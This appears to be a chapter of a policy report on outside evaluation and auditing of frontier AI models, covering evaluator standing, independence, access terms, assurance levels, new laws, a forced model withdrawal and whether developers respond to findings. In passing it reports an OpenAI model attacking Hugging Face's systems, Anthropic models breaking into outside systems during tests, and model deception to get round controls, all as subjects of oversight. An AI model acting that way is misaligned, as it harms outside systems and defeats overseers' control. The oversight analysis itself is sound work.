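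Researchers could test AI reports directly by giving officials the troubleshooting evaluation either as an ordinary report or as a claim tree, with the 12 refusals mentioned in both. They would then ask the officials whether the test rules out a success rate of 40%, how far they believe the result, and whether they would release the model, test further or add safeguards. The answers would measure understanding, trust and action separately.

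Finding enough readers is difficult. If 40% of people notice the problem with the refusals in an ordinary report and 60% notice it in a claim tree, researchers need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit 190 civil servants or safety engineers, but there are probably fewer than 190 people in the world who decide whether to release the most advanced models.

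## Who is entitled to judge, and who must respond

Most of the people who decide whether to release the most advanced models work for the companies that built them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outsiders watch more closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026), and OpenAI's chief executive welcomed the idea. Within a week, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had backed a letter setting conditions for the arrangement (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Access is only one of several things that might entitle someone to judge a model.

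### Grounds for standing

The entitlement to judge, or standing, can come from legal authority, which obliges others to obey or at least to respond. It can also come from expertise, independence from the company under review, or access to its models, logs and staff. People who would be harmed by a wrong decision also have a claim to be heard, even if they have none of these.

| | Legal authority | Expertise | Independence | Access | Exposure to the risk |
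|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decides on its own releases, within the law | Knows its own models best | None | Complete | Shares the risk, but also earns the profit |
| Paid outside evaluator | Only what its contract gives it | Often high | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly to its reputation |
| Government institute | From none to the power to ban | High in a few countries | Free of the developer's money, but not of politics | Often voluntary | Answers to the people exposed |
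| Auditor | From a law or an accreditation scheme | Strong on records and controls, less so on AI | Depends on who pays | Wide, if a law requires it | May be liable for a bad audit |
| Affected public | Through elections and courts | Knows the effects on its own life | High | Almost none | Bears many of the losses |

Nobody in the table has all five grounds. The grounds also tend to conflict, because evaluators usually get access from the developer, who can withdraw it, and expertise from working on advanced models, which few people outside the companies have done.

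Developers do most of the judging at present. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the related complaint that developers usually don't explain why results that often look strong should count as signs of safety. A developer still has to form a judgement, since it makes the release decision and has to answer for it, so the objection is to leaving that judgement unchecked by anyone else.

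Outsiders named in a system card may have helped run the developer's assessment without ever considering whether its conclusions are right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers sometimes bring in outsiders to add skills or staff during busy periods of testing.

Expertise has limits here too. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. METR has also been cautious about the word, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything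 and that its priority was to develop the science.

The public has a claim to judge how much risk it should bear for somebody else's product, even though most people can't tell whether a harness drew out a model's full ability. The 1% cut-off in the example of the firm and the public authority came from counting outsiders' losses. A test can't supply that cut-off, and the developer has no special right to set it.

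### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence that independence changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

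An experiment randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. Each plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers revisited a sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading is most useful to the client. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. This held when the economists compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

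The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest readings, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator reading them had legal power.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some of these changes would also be hard to copy in AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, and a second evaluator can rerun the same 100 troubleshooting tasks, but no comparable measurement can check the claim that a model has no hidden aims. Random assignment needs a long list of competent auditors, but few organisations can test the most advanced models. A central pool of money would be easier to arrange.

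Anthropic also thinks the money for evaluation should come from pooled or government sources, but said in September that neither exists yet. In the same announcement, it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

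Accountancy had a similar problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Accenture's arrangement may work well, but no such board oversees it.

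METR takes no fee from Anthropic and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, says that if developers refused to deal with Redwood officially, it would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. Such a refusal could threaten an evaluator that needs access for most of its work. According to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, many assessors are also small enough to risk depending on developers' money.

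### Friends, colleagues and shared beliefs

Evaluators' personal ties became a political issue in September 2026. Some METR staff came under attack for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers.

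Critics pointed to METR's role in investigating an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face's systems. One of the lead outside investigators is married to an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from the leading developers. Others told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to test their models.

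Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants generally can't audit people they have dated or lived with, and Gyges argues that if METR's employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent, METR itself would probably have to step aside.

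These criticisms describe biases that would push in different directions. Someone who already believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may be too quick to see danger, while someone with friends at the developer may be too slow. The two wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still give too much credit to a company whose staff they like. METR's record doesn't settle the matter, since METR challenged Anthropic's February report but broadly agreed with the August one.

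No experiment like Gujarat's has measured how much friendship or belief affects AI evaluators. The problem extends well beyond METR. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Excluding everyone with ties would leave few experts. Disclosing those ties helps, but a waiting period between working for a developer and evaluating it would help more, and so would a second evaluator who starts from a different view of the danger.

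Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges's other objection is that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes. But legal power isn't enough by itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim, found that its supervisors, who had that power, had been too deferential to the banks.

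### Access and its conditions

By October, six METR staff had desks and company computers at Anthropic, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain categories of information.

Under the terms of METR's November review, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Such terms let readers know whether a redaction matters without revealing what was removed.

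Anthropic's policy also requires outside review of some Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax (2026). This takes some control away from the managers whose report is under review, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's own oversight.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, allow for redaction requests and time to fix what the assessors find. Computer security researchers have long given companies time to make repairs, because an attacker could exploit a flaw as soon as it became public. But Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally sets a 90-day deadline and then publishes even if the company hasn't fixed the problem. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication indefinitely.

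An evaluator who has access, such as a company laptop, still has to find something out. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses this problem. Readers also need to know how far the evaluator's investigation got, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for this.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for advanced AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.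 Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

In the troubleshooting example, an auditor doing a low-level audit might accept the developer's statement that the 34 solved tasks came from the model it plans to sell. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the developer had tested a different model or left out a run.

The levels describe the audit, not the model, so a thorough AAL-2 audit could find that a model is dangerous. A developer could still advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade. Brundage and colleagues guard against stale results by asking auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions change. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work from more auditing, so readers should scrutinise their argument for auditing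 as closely as a developer's argument for its model.

### Findings or recommendations

An evaluator of the troubleshooting test could report only that the model refused 12 tasks. They could also recommend that the developer rerun those tasks with a version that doesn't refuse, or that the developer not release the model yet. The first recommendation requires only knowledge of testing, but the second also requires a value judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be, which Jeffrey wanted to leave to the people who act.

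Evaluators often understand a finding better than its readers do, which is one reason to let them recommend decisions. A board may not realise that 12 refusals could hide a dangerous ability. The bail decisions in Kentucky suggest that busy readers respond to a recommendation even when it adds no new information. Brundage and colleagues include recommendations in their standard audit report, along with the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. An evaluator who finds something alarming but offers no advice may also seem to be evading responsibility.

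There are also good reasons for evaluators not to make recommendations. An evaluator who recommends delay may not be invited back, so a duty to recommend could make them soften their findings. A recommendation to release gives executives somebody else to blame. When the British government set up what is now UK AISI, it said the institute would not be a regulator, which left decisions to people who answer to Parliament.

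Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators who campaign for compulsory testing are asking for rules that would bring them business. He wants them to act as ordinary service companies, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide what to order from them. He also thinks evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic findings about new abilities, because the media and social networks reward such findings. Separating the roles would help with the first problem, but service companies would still have a reason to seek publicity.

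Evaluators can recommend repairs to the evidence, such as rerunning the refused tasks, without claiming authority over the release. If they also comment on the release itself, they can use the kind of conditional statement Betz recommends, such as "If you would accept no more than a 1% chance of a serious incident, this evidence doesn't support release." An executive who releases the model anyway has to say which cut-off they accepted.

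### What new laws require from outsiders

Until recently, developers brought in evaluators by choice, and many arrangements are still voluntary. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that such steps were good but depended only on the companies' goodwill. Lawmakers have begun to impose duties, though what they ask of outside bodies varies.

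Besides a certificate, an outside body can produce an opinion or a report. An opinion is a judgement on somebody else's claims, as when an auditor states whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. A report describes what the evaluator did and found, and may contain no overall judgement.

| Measure | Status | Outside body | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Approved by the legislature, August 2026 | Auditors, some of them designated by a state agency | An audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law |
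| California AB 1405 | Amended in June 2026 to work with SB 813 | Registered AI auditors | A report to the company, in the 2025 version |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Independent auditors | A yearly audit of large developers, from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Independent external evaluators | Reports on model evaluations |

California's SB 813 began as a plan for certificates. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an early version in which companies could volunteer for testing by independent panels and gain some legal immunity if they proved they were following safety standards. The immunity would have made a certificate very valuable to a developer, and so increased the pressure on whoever issued it.

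The bill's later wording is about audits. An Assembly committee's analysis, California State Assembly's *SB 813*, defines a "covered audit" as either a check on whether an AI system complied with state law or an assessment of the system under an "advanced safety standard". In the later text, California Legislature's *SB 813*, the audit instead assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply. An auditor could therefore find every control in place without judging whether the model is dangerous.

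The same text creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency must set the requirements for applicants by 1 January 2028. MLex (2026) reported the legislature's approval of the bill on 31 August. Its companion, AB 1405, is about the auditors themselves. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors amended the two bills to work together.

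CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows how much they will reveal.

The EU code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer sends the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office with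 its own report on the model, and explains why it chose those evaluators. The evaluators don't certify anything. The think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit them, so that someone other than the developer decides who is qualified.

*The Frontier Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, lists several kinds of "critical safety incident" in the text that Rep. Trahan's office published in July. One is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested for deception would record more incidents than one that didn't. But it means that an evaluator's most worrying result may not count as an incident until the model does the same thing in ordinary use.

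The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools. Employers who use these tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish each tool's selection rates by sex and race. The law sets no pass mark for these scores, which leaves the verdict to readers.

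Few readers had an audit report to judge. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. It does only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

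### The forced withdrawal of two models

The US government made a much more forceful judgement on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

The department's standing to judge rested mainly on its legal authority. Export controls govern which goods and technologies may go to foreign countries and people, and were not designed to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets the public comment on new rules and courts overturn arbitrary decisions. The department could therefore weigh the evidence itself, with no general duty to publish it or have an outside expert check it.

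An outsider could see a verdict on 12 June and its reversal 19 days later, but couldn't tell from those events whether Anthropic had changed the models, added safeguards, or convinced officials that they had misread the evidence. Each explanation has different lessons for other developers, so they couldn't learn from the dates alone how to avoid a similar verdict.

An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. The government kept the framework secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see it and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based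 Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to a government's decisions about AI.

Officials can have good reasons for secrecy. Evidence that a model helps with cyberattacks may help attackers, and some of it may come from intelligence sources. A government may also have to act before it can write a proper report. These are reasons to keep details from the public for a time, but officials can still allow a review by cleared outside experts, or publish a short statement of the kind of danger they found and what would make them lift the order.

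The EU's AI Act attaches more conditions to a similar power. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must give reasons when it demands access. It can then tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### What happens after a finding

Most evaluators have no power to withdraw anything, so their findings matter only if somebody responds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether anybody does. It collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

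They then classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if the company took a definite step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and credit the finding. Separately, the study found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

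The study would count a company as not responding if it fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator. It therefore shows that companies responded to at least 14% of the significant findings, and the true figure could be far higher. Companies sometimes have good reasons not to describe a fix, particularly if the description would show attackers what to try next. Careful readers could also disagree about what counts as "proportionate".

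Even so, an outsider can't tell whether a flaw was repaired without an announcement or not repaired at all, and neither can an evaluator deciding whether to test for it again.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from developers. If a company may proceed until an outsider proves there is a danger, the company doesn't have to prove safety. The Belfer results suggest that even proving the danger may not be enough. This criticism fairly describes a system in which nobody has to reply to the findings, but it doesn't apply to all evaluation, since a law could require a good evaluation before release.

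Even members of Congress can have trouble getting an answer. They can send a company questions by letter, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige it to reply. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, lawmakers sent the company questions on 10 August. Anthropic's reply didn't address whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and lawmakers asked again in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. They also asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its own review.

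In other fields, investigators can require a response without having the power to decide what is done. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order them. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it, and must give reasons for refusing. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever has the power to act. Under official guidance, coroners should not prescribe the remedy. The recipient has 56 days to explain what they will do, or why they will do nothing.

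Somebody has to answer both the board, which makes recommendations, and the coroner, who only reports. A similar rule for AI would let evaluators leave the release decision to others without their findings going unanswered. The developer in the troubleshooting example would have to state whether it had rerun the 12 refused tasks and, if not, why not. The developer could still give an empty reply, but the evaluator and the regulator could cite that reply later. A 56-day deadline would be too long for a company that releases new models every few months, so the reply to a finding that bears on a release would have to come before the launch.
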